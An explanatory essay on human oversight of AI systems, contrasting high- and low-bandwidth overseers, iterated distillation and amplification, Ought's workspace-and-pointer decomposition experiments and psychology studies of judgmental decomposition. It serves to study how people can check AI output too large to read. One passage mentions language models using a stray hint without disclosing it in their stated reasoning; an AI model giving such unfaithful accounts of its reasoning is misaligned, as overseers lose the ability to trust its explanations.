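# High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth human oversight, and when decomposition helps

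## What do high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight mean?

In human oversight of AI, a person judges how good an AI system's output is, and developers use her judgement to train the system or to decide whether anyone should rely on the output. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call this person the overseer, whether or not AI assistants help her. High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight are two models of how much she takes in for each judgement. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as her time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see only inputs from a small finite set, in practice a few words at a time, and other people who see equally little do the rest of the work.

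This matters in practice because AI systems now produce work that nobody can check by reading it once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model that it had not made public. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came out of an evaluation in which OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. With its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. About 42% of the main results have such a version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain issues, as The Free Press Journal reports, and some did. One day after the release, OpenAI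 withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which had broken a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used, and it revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The number of manuscripts is part of the problem. At one working day per manuscript, which is fast for a research proof, one mathematician would need about three years to check the whole collection. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming, according to Infobae. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialty. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a formal verification.

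Reviewers can easily handle a large volume of papers by dividing them up, but that doesn't help when a single paper is too difficult. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean helps where a formal version exists, but it can't be used to determine whether a theorem is new or worth having. For everything else, a reviewer needs a way to judge an argument she cannot take in whole.

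### Dividing a question

One way is to divide the judgment into smaller questions. Suppose the question is "Does this manuscript prove its main theorem?" and the proof relies on three lemmas. An overseer could ask whether each lemma holds, whether the theorem follows from them, and whether the lemmas use the definitions given at the start. If a lemma is too hard to judge, the person who receives it can divide it again. The questions form a tree, with the original question, called the root question, at the top and questions small enough for somebody to answer directly at the bottom. Dividing a question this way is called decomposition, and using the answers to its subquestions to answer it is called recombination.

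Recombining the answers to subquestions carries over any errors in them. In OpenAI's collection, the success of both derived papers depends on the answer to a subquestion about a construction in another manuscript. A referee who checked every new line in the derived papers but never asked that subquestion could have passed both.

In this example, people split up the work of judging an answer that somebody else has produced. This is called factored evaluation. In factored cognition, which is more ambitious, people solve the problem itself through many small, mostly independent tasks, each with little context. "Context" means everything a person or a model can see while answering one question.

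Trees grow quickly. If every question has two subquestions, a tree of 20 levels contains a little over a million questions, and at 15 minutes each they would take about 131 working years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a way round this cost, iterated distillation and amplification, and most of the debate about bandwidth started from it. It alternates two steps:

1. Amplification. A person answers questions with the help of two assistants, who to begin with are simply copies of her, that is, other people who work as she does. The group of three is slower than one person and more capable.
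2. Distillation. Developers train a fast model to reproduce the answers that the group gives. Plain imitation would probably not be enough for this, and the developers would also need to test the model against inputs that somebody has designed to make it fail.

In the next round, copies of the fast model replace the people in the group. If the training worked, each copy is about as capable as the whole earlier group, so the new group of three behaves like a deeper tree. After many rounds, the developers have an approximation of a tree that no one could have run, without ever running more than three nodes at once. This works only if the model is faithful to the group in every round.

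### Workspaces and pointers

In 2018, Ought, a non-profit, planned experiments to try decomposition with real people. Its design used workspaces to set what each person could see and do. A workspace is an isolated setting in which one person works on one question for a short time, such as 15 minutes. She can ask subquestions, read the answers, and reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace with a different person in it. She also has a budget to divide among her subquestions, which keeps the tree of subquestions from growing indefinitely.

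The isolation is deliberate. People who spend a week on a problem develop hunches and half-formed concepts that they never write down and that nobody can inspect afterwards. In a workspace, a person has only the question, the sub-answers and 15 minutes. Workers can communicate only through written messages, so an observer can read all the reasoning. One can then treat a worker as a rule that takes a context and returns an action. When the same context appears again, the system can reuse the first worker's action instead of asking a second person.

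Plain written messages would make the scheme nearly useless for large objects. The question "Why did the protagonist crash the car in this novel?" refers to a whole novel, which is too long to include in the question, just as a long essay is too long to include in a reply. Messages can therefore combine ordinary text with pointers, which are references to large objects. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on without reading what it refers to.

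Pointers let a group of people process a text even if each of them sees very little of it. Suppose the root question is whether a certain word occurs in a book of 100,000 words. The person at the top holds a pointer to the book and a pointer to the word. She asks for the two halves of the book, puts the same question about each half, and answers "yes" if either reply is "yes". Everyone below her does the same until a pointer leads to a single word, which someone compares with the target word. The tree contains about 200,000 questions and is 17 halvings deep. No one reads more than one word of the book, and the person at the top doesn't need to know which word she is looking for.

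This works because the search splits into identical, independent pieces. It is much less obvious how to split the question of why the protagonist crashed the car, since the reasons may be spread over twenty chapters. Pointers and subquestions together can express any algorithm, so the open question is whether people can find the right one when each of them has 15 minutes and a small part of the material.

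### Two overseers

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders noticed that Christiano's writings suggested two different answers to how much a human overseer may read. He called them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight, and people have used those names since. He presented both as his own reading of Christiano's posts and said he might have misread them.

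Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer is a human who has between 15 minutes and a day to handle an input. She can look at as much of the input as time allows, and at the results of any part of the task she delegates. She accepts requests in ordinary language, and her main obligation is to try to be helpful. This is close to how a competent manager or a journal editor works, and Saunders thought that some version of it could already be built in 2018. It is an open question whether difficult tasks can be broken into pieces that fit her time.

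The low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set. The restriction covers both the question she receives and the answers to her subquestions, so she cannot avoid it by asking for a long report. She can use pointers to pass information to copies of herself without looking at it. Christiano chose such a strict limit for security, because some input might corrupt an overseer who reads anything, and people can hope to vet a small set. Saunders started from the high-bandwidth picture and came to think that Christiano's plan depended on the low-bandwidth one.

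Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. If the set of possible inputs is finite, one could show her each input once, record her responses, and use the resulting table in her place, and the system would work as before. By his test, anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should doubt equally that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. The word search passes this test easily, because each person above the bottom level combines two yes-or-no replies, and a table with four rows could do that part of her job.

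The test is useful because it shows that putting a sensible person at each node doesn't give the system all of her tact, general knowledge and ability to notice when something looks wrong. A table of responses to two-word inputs holds only what shows up in her reactions to two words. The rest has to come from the way the nodes work together.

### How small is the set?

Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Saunders translated these sizes into familiar objects. Picking out one member of a set of N equally likely inputs takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the smaller set corresponds to about 26.6 bits and the larger to about 99.7. Dividing these figures by the number of bits in a pixel, a letter or a word gives the number of pixels, letters or words that an overseer could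 see at once.

| What the overseer sees | Bits per unit | Units in 26.6 bits | Units in 99.7 bits | Saunders's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 6 to 24 |
| Lowercase letters, in any order | 4.7 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 5 to 20 |
| Words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, in any order | 13.3 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English text | depends on the text | – | – | 10 to 38 |

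Rounding down reproduces his figures, except that 21 letters would fit where he gives 20.

Unlike the other rows, the last one depends on an assumption about the entropy of English per word, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the next word given the words before it. Most sequences of English words are nonsense, so a set limited to likely passages can include longer ones, and how much longer depends on this entropy. The row's range of 10 to 38 words implies about 2.6 bits per word, equivalent to choosing each word from about six equally likely candidates. That seems low. A common round figure for English prose is one bit per character, or six bits for a five-letter word and its space. The two sets would then allow 4 and 16 words, or 2 and 9 at ten bits per word. So the smaller set allows a phrase, and the larger one allows a sentence, perhaps a long one.

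A high-bandwidth overseer reads far more than these amounts. At 250 words a minute, she reads 3,750 words in 15 minutes. There are 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length from the 10,000-word vocabulary. Most are gibberish, but any plausible estimate of how many make sense is still far above 10³⁰.

The number of inputs also affects how literally to take the lookup table. At one minute per input, a person would need about 830 working years to fill in a table of 10⁸ inputs, which a large organisation could do in one year. A table of 10³⁰ inputs would take one person around 10²⁴ years. Nobody could compile a table at the upper end of Christiano's range by hand, so there it serves as a way of thinking about the overseer.

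In the word search, the workers at the bottom compare two words. If both come from the 10,000-word vocabulary, there are 10⁸ possible pairs, which fill the smaller set completely. Adding a second kind of task would require a smaller vocabulary.

### Three meanings of "bandwidth"

People use the word for at least three quantities, and evidence about one of them can easily pass for evidence about another.

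Saunders describes the high-bandwidth overseer in terms of reading time, which ranges from 15 minutes to a day, and the low-bandwidth overseer in terms of the size of the set of permitted inputs. In discussions of workspaces, "low-bandwidth" has often meant that questions and answers are short, a sentence or two each.

Short messages tend to be quick to read and to come from smaller sets, which is probably why one word has been used for all these quantities. But one can be large while another is small. An overseer could spend a whole day thinking about two words. A form with 26 tick boxes, each with a paragraph of explanation, might take ten minutes to read, yet there are only 67 million ways to fill it in, fewer than 10⁸. A 20-word message is much quicker to read, but a free choice of words from the 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁸⁰ possible messages. Even at six bits per word, there are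 about 10³⁶ likely English sentences of that length. So a message of one ordinary sentence can come from a set larger than the size that Christiano thought probably unsafe.

An experiment in which people exchange single sentences is therefore low-bandwidth in message length, but it may be far from low-bandwidth in Saunders's sense, because participants can still draw on most of what they know about language and the world. Their success would not show that lookup tables could also succeed, and a stricter limit is unlikely to help if they fail.

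Below, "low-bandwidth overseer" has Saunders's meaning of a person limited to a small finite set of inputs. "Narrow view" is looser and covers anyone who sees only a small piece of the material, such as one page, one sentence or two words. A person with a wide view may read as much of the input and sub-results as her time allows.

### Two separate choices

Dividing a question is a separate decision from limiting how much each person sees. Referees can split up a long proof while each remains free to read any page. But limiting what each person sees does force division when the material exceeds that limit, which may be why people so often treat the two as one proposal.

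Whether a question needs dividing depends on whether it is within one person's reach, meaning she could answer it herself by reading what it depends on in the time she has. A mathematician may be unable to check a proof in 15 minutes but able to check it easily in a week. Combining the two distinctions gives four situations, illustrated here by checking a proof.

| | Wide view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|
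| **Within one person's reach** | A specialist reads a short proof from beginning to end and judges it. | Twenty people judge the same short proof, one line each, though any of them could have read all of it. |
| **Beyond one person's reach** | A team divides a long proof. Each member can consult the whole text, and the coordinator reads their reports in full. | The long proof goes out in fragments, and nobody sees more than a few lines, including the people who recombine the answers. |

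The upper left cell needs no decomposition. The case for decomposition is clearest in the lower left, because nobody could do the work alone. In the upper right, critics ask why anyone would decompose the task when one person could have read the proof. Christiano's plan eventually has to work in the lower right, since it is supposed to scale to questions far beyond any individual while each overseer sees almost nothing.

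A result in one cell is little evidence about neighbouring cells without an argument connecting them. Saunders connects the left and right columns by arguing that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, and that if it succeeds, people might be able to break each of its subtasks down further into low-bandwidth ones. The first claim is fairly safe, because a person who may read everything can choose to read little. Saunders presents the second only as a possibility, and the car crash in the novel suggests why.

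Some designs fall between the columns. If workers may have lost track of the purpose of their task, a designer can show them the root question again at a later step, which is known as re-grounding. This adds about a sentence to each worker's context and doesn't change how the question is divided.

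## How can dividing a question put its answer within a person's reach?

When a question is too large for one person, even one who may read whatever she likes, she can give parts of it to other people. For example, a journal editor who can't judge the statistics in a submission asks a statistician whether they are sound. She reads a one-page reply and makes a decision she couldn't have made alone.

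A division like this gets her an answer that was out of her reach only if all of the following hold:

- She can name useful parts without knowing the answer.
- Each part is within somebody's reach, though not necessarily hers.
- The replies fit into what she can read in the time she has.
- Combining the replies is easier than answering the original question.

The editor's request meets all four. With a long book, it is easier to see where they fail.

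### Reading a novel in 15 minutes

A novel of 100,000 words is far too long for someone who can read only 3,750 words in her 15 minutes, but 27 people can read it between them, at about 3,700 words each. If each of them writes a summary of 130 words, the summaries come to 3,510 words, which one more person can read in about 14 minutes. (Researchers later trained a language model to summarise whole books by a scheme of this kind.)

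These figures leave the readers almost no time to write and the person at the top less than a minute to think. If everyone reads for ten minutes and keeps five for writing and thinking, the novel needs 40 readers, and each summary can be no longer than 62 words. With less reading time, each summary must be shorter, because there are more summaries and the person at the top can read fewer words in total.

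Dividing the novel reduces how much each person has to do, but not the total work. Twenty-eight people at 15 minutes each spend seven hours, while one person could read the novel in six hours and 40 minutes. An overseer with a full working day could read the book herself and would need to divide only texts longer than about 120,000 words. Longer texts can be handled by adding a layer of people. At 15 minutes each, a million words would take 267 readers, ten people to condense their summaries, and one person at the top, so ten times the length needs about ten times the people.

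Suppose the question is which characters die, and how. The person at the top can send it to all 27 readers without knowing anything about the plot. Each reader can list the deaths in her few pages in 130 words, and combining the replies means merging the lists. The merged list may need correcting, for instance if the captain who drowns in one part is called Edward in another, but a follow-up question can settle that.

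Now suppose the question is whether the narrator lied about where he was on the night of the fire. In chapter 3 he mentions that he took the last train home. In chapter 19 a shopkeeper grumbles that no trains ran that month. Each remark looks trivial to the person who reads it, so neither reader has a reason to include it in her 130-word summary, and the summaries leave out the evidence needed to answer the question. The person at the top could have told everyone to look out for trains, but only if she already suspected that trains mattered. She can open the book at any page, but that doesn't help much if she doesn't know where to look.

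### Any algorithm, at a price

People can catch the narrator's contradiction without suspecting anything in advance. They can cut the novel into 54 pieces of about 1,850 words, short enough for one reader to take two at a time, and check every pair for contradictions. Checking all 1,431 pairs takes 358 hours, and one of the pairs contains both remarks about the trains.

If exposing the lie takes three remarks together, the pieces must shrink to 1,250 words so that a reader can read three together. That makes 80 pieces and 82,160 combinations, or about ten working years of reading. Four remarks would need 5.2 million combinations and about 645 working years. The procedure is correct, but each additional remark multiplies the work by around sixty, so it soon becomes impractical.

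Trees of short tasks can express any algorithm, a property that Ought (2018) calls computational universality. To run a program, a machine repeatedly fetches the next instruction, looks up a couple of values, applies the instruction and stores the result. A person who has no idea what the program is for can do any one of these steps in a minute, using pointers in place of the data. So a tree of workers could act as the interpreter for a programming language and run any program written in it.

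This universality doesn't guarantee that the workers can answer a question, because they have to find the right algorithm first. A laptop is universal in much the same sense, but it can't prove a theorem unless somebody writes a program that does so.

Universality also doesn't limit how long the program takes. Ought gives the example of a tree that works out how two sentences are related without relying on anyone's intuitions about the language. It might start by computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases. Ought acknowledges that this is intractable as it stands, and adds that finding the right way to divide this task is substantially harder than doing it.

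Ought could accept exponential growth in the work because it hoped that distilled models would eventually replace whole branches of the tree. Automating 90% of the individual steps would not be enough. It would leave people with a tenth of the work, but in a tree where every question has two subquestions, three or four more levels would bring the human work back to about its original amount.

### The problem in the middle of the textbook

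Ought's own example of a hard case is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved many easier exercises and picked up concepts and habits from them. Ought's workers haven't read the first half of the book, and they have 15 minutes each.

A standard exercise in algebra shows what they are missing. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the rotations of a wheel, and it is cyclic if repeating one of its elements produces all the others. The exercise is to show that every group with 15 elements is cyclic. One solution is to count the subgroups, which are the smaller groups inside such a group. By a well-known theorem, the number of subgroups with five elements must divide 3 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so there is exactly one. The number with three elements must divide 5 and leave a remainder of 1 when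 divided by 3, so there is also exactly one. These two subgroups contain seven elements in total, since they share one. The other eight elements belong to no smaller group, so each of them generates the whole group.

Once somebody has laid out the solution like this, an outsider with the theorem in front of her can check any line of it in a few minutes. The hard part is thinking to count subgroups at all. Students think of it because they have spent weeks on problems where similar counting worked, and looking up the definitions of "group" and "cyclic" doesn't replace that practice.

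Ought did not have a clear answer to this. It suggested that workers could begin by stating explicitly what each sentence in the relevant parts of the textbook means, so that others could later ask whether one statement implies another. Ought acknowledges that this resembles AI researchers' attempts decades ago to build intelligence from hand-written symbols and rules. The main advantage it claims over those attempts is that its approach can tolerate exponential amounts of work.

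A high-bandwidth overseer can solve this problem much more easily by asking an algebraist. A part of the question is within reach if anyone available has the training to answer it, even if that training took years. Most large projects work this way, which is a good reason to expect decomposition to help when the helpers are specialists with a long time to read. This approach fails on questions that nobody yet has the training to answer.

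### Asking how to divide

When a worker has trouble finding a way to divide a question, she can make that a question too. In Ought's version, she first asks what approach to take, then asks someone else what happens if they apply it. She can spend more of her budget on choosing the approach than on carrying it out. She can also ask how to look for approaches in the first place.

In the case of the novel, a good adviser might suggest asking all 27 readers for everything the narrator claims about the night of the fire, then sending them the collected claims and asking whether anything in their own parts conflicts. The train comes up in the first round, and the shopkeeper's remark comes up in the second. This takes 54 readings, plus a little time to read the claims, compared with 1,431 readings for the blind search through pairs.

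The adviser had to see that the question was about claims and conflicts, which isn't very hard. In the algebra exercise, though, "count the subgroups" is most of the solution, so anyone who could give that advice could probably have solved the problem. More generally, people's first subquestions about a hard problem are often poor, and they find better ones by working on the poor ones for a while. Someone who has to propose an approach before any work has been done lacks that experience. The person who divides the question can come back later and ask what to do given what she has found so far, but her adviser then has to spend time reading the findings, and 15 minutes is enough for only a few rounds. This seems to me the strongest practical reason for giving the person at the top a day instead of 15 minutes.

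A small contrast in early work with language models also suggests that following a given division of a problem is easier than finding one. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, examples that worked through nested arithmetic one operation at a time. Accuracy on the simplest expressions rose from 15% to 66%. On multiple-choice word problems with five options, the model scored between 21% and 22%, barely above chance, with or without worked solutions as examples. EleutherAI partly blamed noisy data, but it also suspected that the worked solutions left out the conceptual leap from the words to the calculation. GPT-3 is long outdated, so its scores matter less here than the contrast between the two tasks.

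### Guessing large numbers

Psychologists have tested whether dividing a question helps a single person who can still see the whole question, mostly using numerical estimates. The person estimates a quantity by guessing several others and multiplying them. Forecasting researchers call this judgmental decomposition, and a quick, rough version is known as a Fermi estimate.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five such problems. One was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students guessed directly. The others estimated the population (for example, 200 million), the size of an average family (3.5), the share of families with cameras (70%), the share of those cameras that were Polaroids (25%), the packs used per owner (six), and the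 share of film that was colour (80%). These example figures give 48 million packs, and the true figure was 51 million.

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a ratio of 5 means that a guess was five times too high or too low. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, dividing the question gave significantly better estimates in nine and slightly worse ones in only one. For the number of families in the United States, where direct guesses were already good, the median ratio was 1.3 with both methods in one group, while in another it was 1.4 for direct guesses and 1.2 for divided ones. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of divided ones.

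The hardest problem was to estimate how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia schools had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Dividing the question reduced the median ratio from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in the other, a large improvement that still left the answers too far off to be useful. The schools had sent 66.5 million cards. Even if 300,000 pupils had taken part, they would have averaged more than 200 cards each, which few people would guess, so this part of the question was about as hard to estimate as the whole.

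### When division made guesses worse

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that dividing a question helps in most situations. Nearly twenty years later, in *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected it to help only where the quantity is hard to estimate directly, people make smaller relative errors on the parts, and those errors don't all run in the same direction.

The last two requirements matter because errors multiply along with the guesses. Two guesses that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. Suppose that a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and that four guesses replace it. If all four err in the same direction by the same factor, that factor has to be below about 1.8 for the division to pay. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and each guess can typically be wrong by a factor of up to about 3.2. (Longer chains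 of judgements raise further problems of this sort.)

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to direct or divided versions of ten problems. The table gives the geometric means of the error ratios. The last column is one ratio divided by the other.

| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Divided guess | Effect of dividing |
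|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times better |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times worse |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times worse |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times worse |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times better |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times worse |
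| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times better |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times better |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times better |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times better |

MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the result for the six large quantities when they describe it as approximately a 20-fold improvement. They subtracted the divided ratio from the direct ratio for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78, which isn't a factor of improvement. Going by the last column, the middle two of the six improved 1.7-fold and 6.6-fold. The 458% loss they report for the four small quantities comes from the same kind of subtraction.

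The inaccuracy of direct guesses may matter more than size. Dividing the question improved estimates by far the most for car accidents, wheat and the area of the country, the three quantities on which direct guesses were worst. The improvements for shoes and trousers were so small that they could be due to chance.

The two bad results among the small quantities have a more specific explanation. The divisions for Argentine immigrants and bank failures both included the population of the United States, and the median guesses at it were wrong by factors of 1.97 and 1.42 respectively. A question with the answer 2,800 became a calculation involving a number in the hundreds of millions, the sort of number that division should help people avoid. In the immigrants problem, people also disagreed as widely about each part as about the total. Without these two problems, the small quantities show one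 modest gain and one negligible loss. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that a bad division does harm, but rather weak evidence that dividing small quantities is itself harmful.

MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalyzed older data, including a 1988 experiment by MacGregor and other colleagues. On six of its problems, which had very large answers and wide disagreement among participants, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct guesses and 3.0 for divided ones. On five more familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, it was 1.8 for direct guesses and 2.3 for divided ones. They chose the boundaries between these categories when they already had the data. After this reanalysis, they also changed the threshold for an extreme number from more than seven digits to seven or more, so the area of the United States, which has exactly seven digits and showed a 20-fold gain, counted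 as extreme.

The people who worked through the parts rated their own knowledge lower than the direct guessers rated theirs on all six problems for which the researchers collected ratings. Both groups were badly overconfident. Direct guessers expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who divided the problem expected 33%, but only 9% did. An overseer therefore can't tell from her own confidence whether dividing a question has helped her.

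### Who finds the parts?

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the division, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can find useful parts themselves. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who divided two problems on their own with 11 who were given a division. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but not significantly. According to Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, people can learn to make complete and useful divisions for checking someone else's estimate. Wrong facts in the parts could still seriously bias the result.

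The most discouraging evidence comes from *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), in which people estimated almanac quantities directly, with a division supplied by the researchers, or with a division of their own. Neither kind of division significantly improved accuracy, and neither was better than the other. Direct guesses tended to be too low and divided ones too high, so division replaced one bias with another. MacGregor and Armstrong report that the participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so a part can feel easier without leading to a better answer.

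The evidence is thinner for probabilities. Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event by multiplying the chances of everything that has to happen first. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum review, found hardly any tests of whether this beats a direct forecast. It quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who noted that dividing a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra judgements tire people out. However, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions. Their probabilities were more accurate and more consistent when they worked through a related event first. Answering general-knowledge questions is quite different from forecasting a chain of future events, so these results are only weak evidence about forecasting.

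In the newest experiments, reported in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into chatrooms of four and told half the groups to break each estimate into smaller ones. They told the other half to share their first guesses and combine them as they liked. The groups that divided the problem made smaller errors, though the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

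In a further experiment, 160 people were told to divide each question, half of them working in groups of four and half alone. Both improved on their first guesses, by about 0.7 standard deviations in the groups and 0.3 for people working alone. Since everybody divided, the solo gain might only reflect the extra minutes spent on each question. The groups' larger gain may have come from people correcting one another. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that phrases such as "too much" were much more common in group chats than in solo notes, and were associated with slightly smaller errors. One question asked how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. If one person guesses ten steps per floor, another can object that fifteen is more likely, but only if she can see that guess in the chat.

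## Why split a question that a person can already answer?

Ought proposed dividing questions even when one person could answer them, and a reader of its published 2018 talk asked why. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the Ought co-founder who gave the talk, had explained in a comment that the distilled model learns only to go from the question to the final answer produced by the tree of sub-questions, not the steps in between. The tree is usually far too large to write out, so there is no complete set of steps to copy. The reader replied that the tree then seemed pointless, because a few experts reasoning normally, with everything in view, could supply the same answers with much less work.

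Suppose one person can answer a question in an hour, and a tree of 127 workspaces can answer it too. If each workspace takes 15 minutes, the tree takes about 32 hours in total. In that time the person could have answered 32 questions and given the developers 32 training examples instead of one.

The reader also suspected that the approach was circular. Developers worry that a model trained on difficult questions and answers will learn to reason in ways nobody intended, so they ask people to write out their reasoning in small steps. For some tasks, the written-out version takes exponential time to run. To avoid running it, the developers train a model on questions and answers from the written-out version, which is the kind of training they were worried about.

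The reader had no objection to dividing a task that is too hard for one person, only to giving people a narrow view of a question that one person could answer.

A model trained only on pairs of questions and answers learns the same thing from the same pairs, whoever produced them. So there is a good reason to split a question that a person can already answer only if the tree of subquestions produces different pairs, or if the developers keep something besides the pairs.

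### A record of the reasoning

Isolated workspaces leave a written record of the reasoning. Stuhlmüller wanted reasoning to be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, and he saw isolated steps as a way to enforce the last two.

Written explanations often leave out the real reason for a judgement. An examiner who recognises a favourite student's handwriting may decide on a good mark and then write three sentences about the essay's clear structure. The sentences are easy to read and may be true, but they don't mention the handwriting that influenced the mark. If one person judges the structure, another judges the evidence, and a third turns their reports into a mark without seeing the essay, the handwriting can't sway the third person directly. It can still sway the other two unless somebody types the essay out first. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness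 of Model Generated Reasoning* applies the same idea to language models. If a model answers each subquestion in a new context, it has less opportunity to use a stray hint in the original question without mentioning it.

However, the record describes the tree, and people eventually use a neural network trained to give the same answers. Ought hoped that a system built from its workspaces could reach a bad outcome only through a series of steps that people had endorsed, though it called this far from a guarantee. The distilled network doesn't take those steps. It may reach the same answers in a completely different way, and it may answer an unfamiliar question differently. Stuhlmüller treated checking for this as a separate problem that might require tools for examining what happens inside a neural network.

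So most of this reply depends on the developers keeping the tree after training. If they discard it, it is useful only before training, when an auditor can find a bad step and remove the answers that depended on it. Experts who talk a problem over in a room leave no comparable record, although they could write down much more than people usually do. Whether audits justify 32 times the labour depends on how often they find a problem.

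### Steps that repeat

Reusing stored responses saves much more work when a question is split into small steps, because small steps recur often and whole questions rarely do. For example, applying an operation to every item in a list always takes the same few steps: check whether the list is empty, take the first item, apply the operation and pass on the rest.

A model can extend this to situations that merely resemble earlier ones, as long as it leaves unfamiliar ones to people, but it has to be very good at telling the two apart. If it gets 1% of steps wrong, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In a separate project, Ought tried to predict people's considered judgements, and by 2018 it had found this hard.

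Here the model learns the steps, so the reader's premise doesn't hold. But somebody then has to run the decomposition tree for each new question, which is possible only if the tree is fairly small. If the tree is exponentially large, developers have to distil whole branches at once, which again means training on questions and answers.

Stuhlmüller also suggested using small steps to generate training data, after which developers can discard the steps. A person who divides a question well has in effect written a procedure that a machine can apply to far more material than she could read. Ought's online primer, *Factored Cognition*, calls such procedures recipes. Ought worked on one for finding out whether a medical study used a placebo and, if so, what it was. If the recipe is reliable, running it on 10,000 papers produces 10,000 training examples, whereas someone who answers by reading has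 to read all 10,000. Decomposition then takes less human work than reading, provided that machines can do nearly all of the steps.

Iterated distillation gives a further reason to train on easy questions. Many of the subquestions that the model must answer in the next round are simple, and a model trained only on difficult root questions might handle them badly. However, a person could answer these easy questions directly, so including them in the training data doesn't require splitting them.

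### A language that no judge knows

An English speaker can tell in seconds whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ought split this task into a tree of smaller questions for a purpose beyond the task itself. Knowing English doesn't help with a language that none of the judges know, but a procedure that never relied on that knowledge might still work.

This reply holds even if the tree does worse than a person on questions the person can already answer, because the tree would also produce answers that people reasoning normally could not. English would serve as practice, since researchers can compare the tree's answers with those of native speakers. If the two agree in English, French and Korean, researchers have some reason to trust the tree in a language with no native speakers to ask.

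It is hard to tell, though, whether the workers have stopped relying on what the English words mean. Anyone can see that "Every blicket is red" contradicts "This blicket is green" without knowing what a blicket is. But a worker sees that "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is playing chess" because she knows about sleep and chess. If the tree depends on that knowledge, its success in English is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Designers could prevent this by replacing the words with pointers that workers may not open. This is one of the few arguments here for narrowing what people see rather than just dividing the question.

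Without knowing what she knows, the workers would have to learn from a mass of foreign text what its words mean and how the things they refer to behave. Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" here. The examples in his talk divided particular questions, such as one asking for a numerical estimate. To go far beyond what the overseer could tackle herself, people would have to write general algorithms for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought would be harder to get right. This reply fully answers the objection if it works, but nobody in the discussion showed how to make it work.

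### Judging experts

A follow-up comment under the talk pointed to a different answer. In 2019 Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, described the problem behind its newer experiments. A person wants experts to work on hard problems, but she can't tell whether their work is good because it is too complex. Christiano wanted to know whether she could still reward good work by applying factored evaluation repeatedly, dividing the evaluation into smaller pieces and giving these to other experts, whom she would reward in the same way.

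Economists have long studied how to pay people for work that is hard to monitor, but they usually assume that the employer can observe at least part of the outcome. For example, someone who hires a careless builder can see when the roof leaks. But a health ministry that commissions a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years has to decide how to use it long before learning whether it was accurate.

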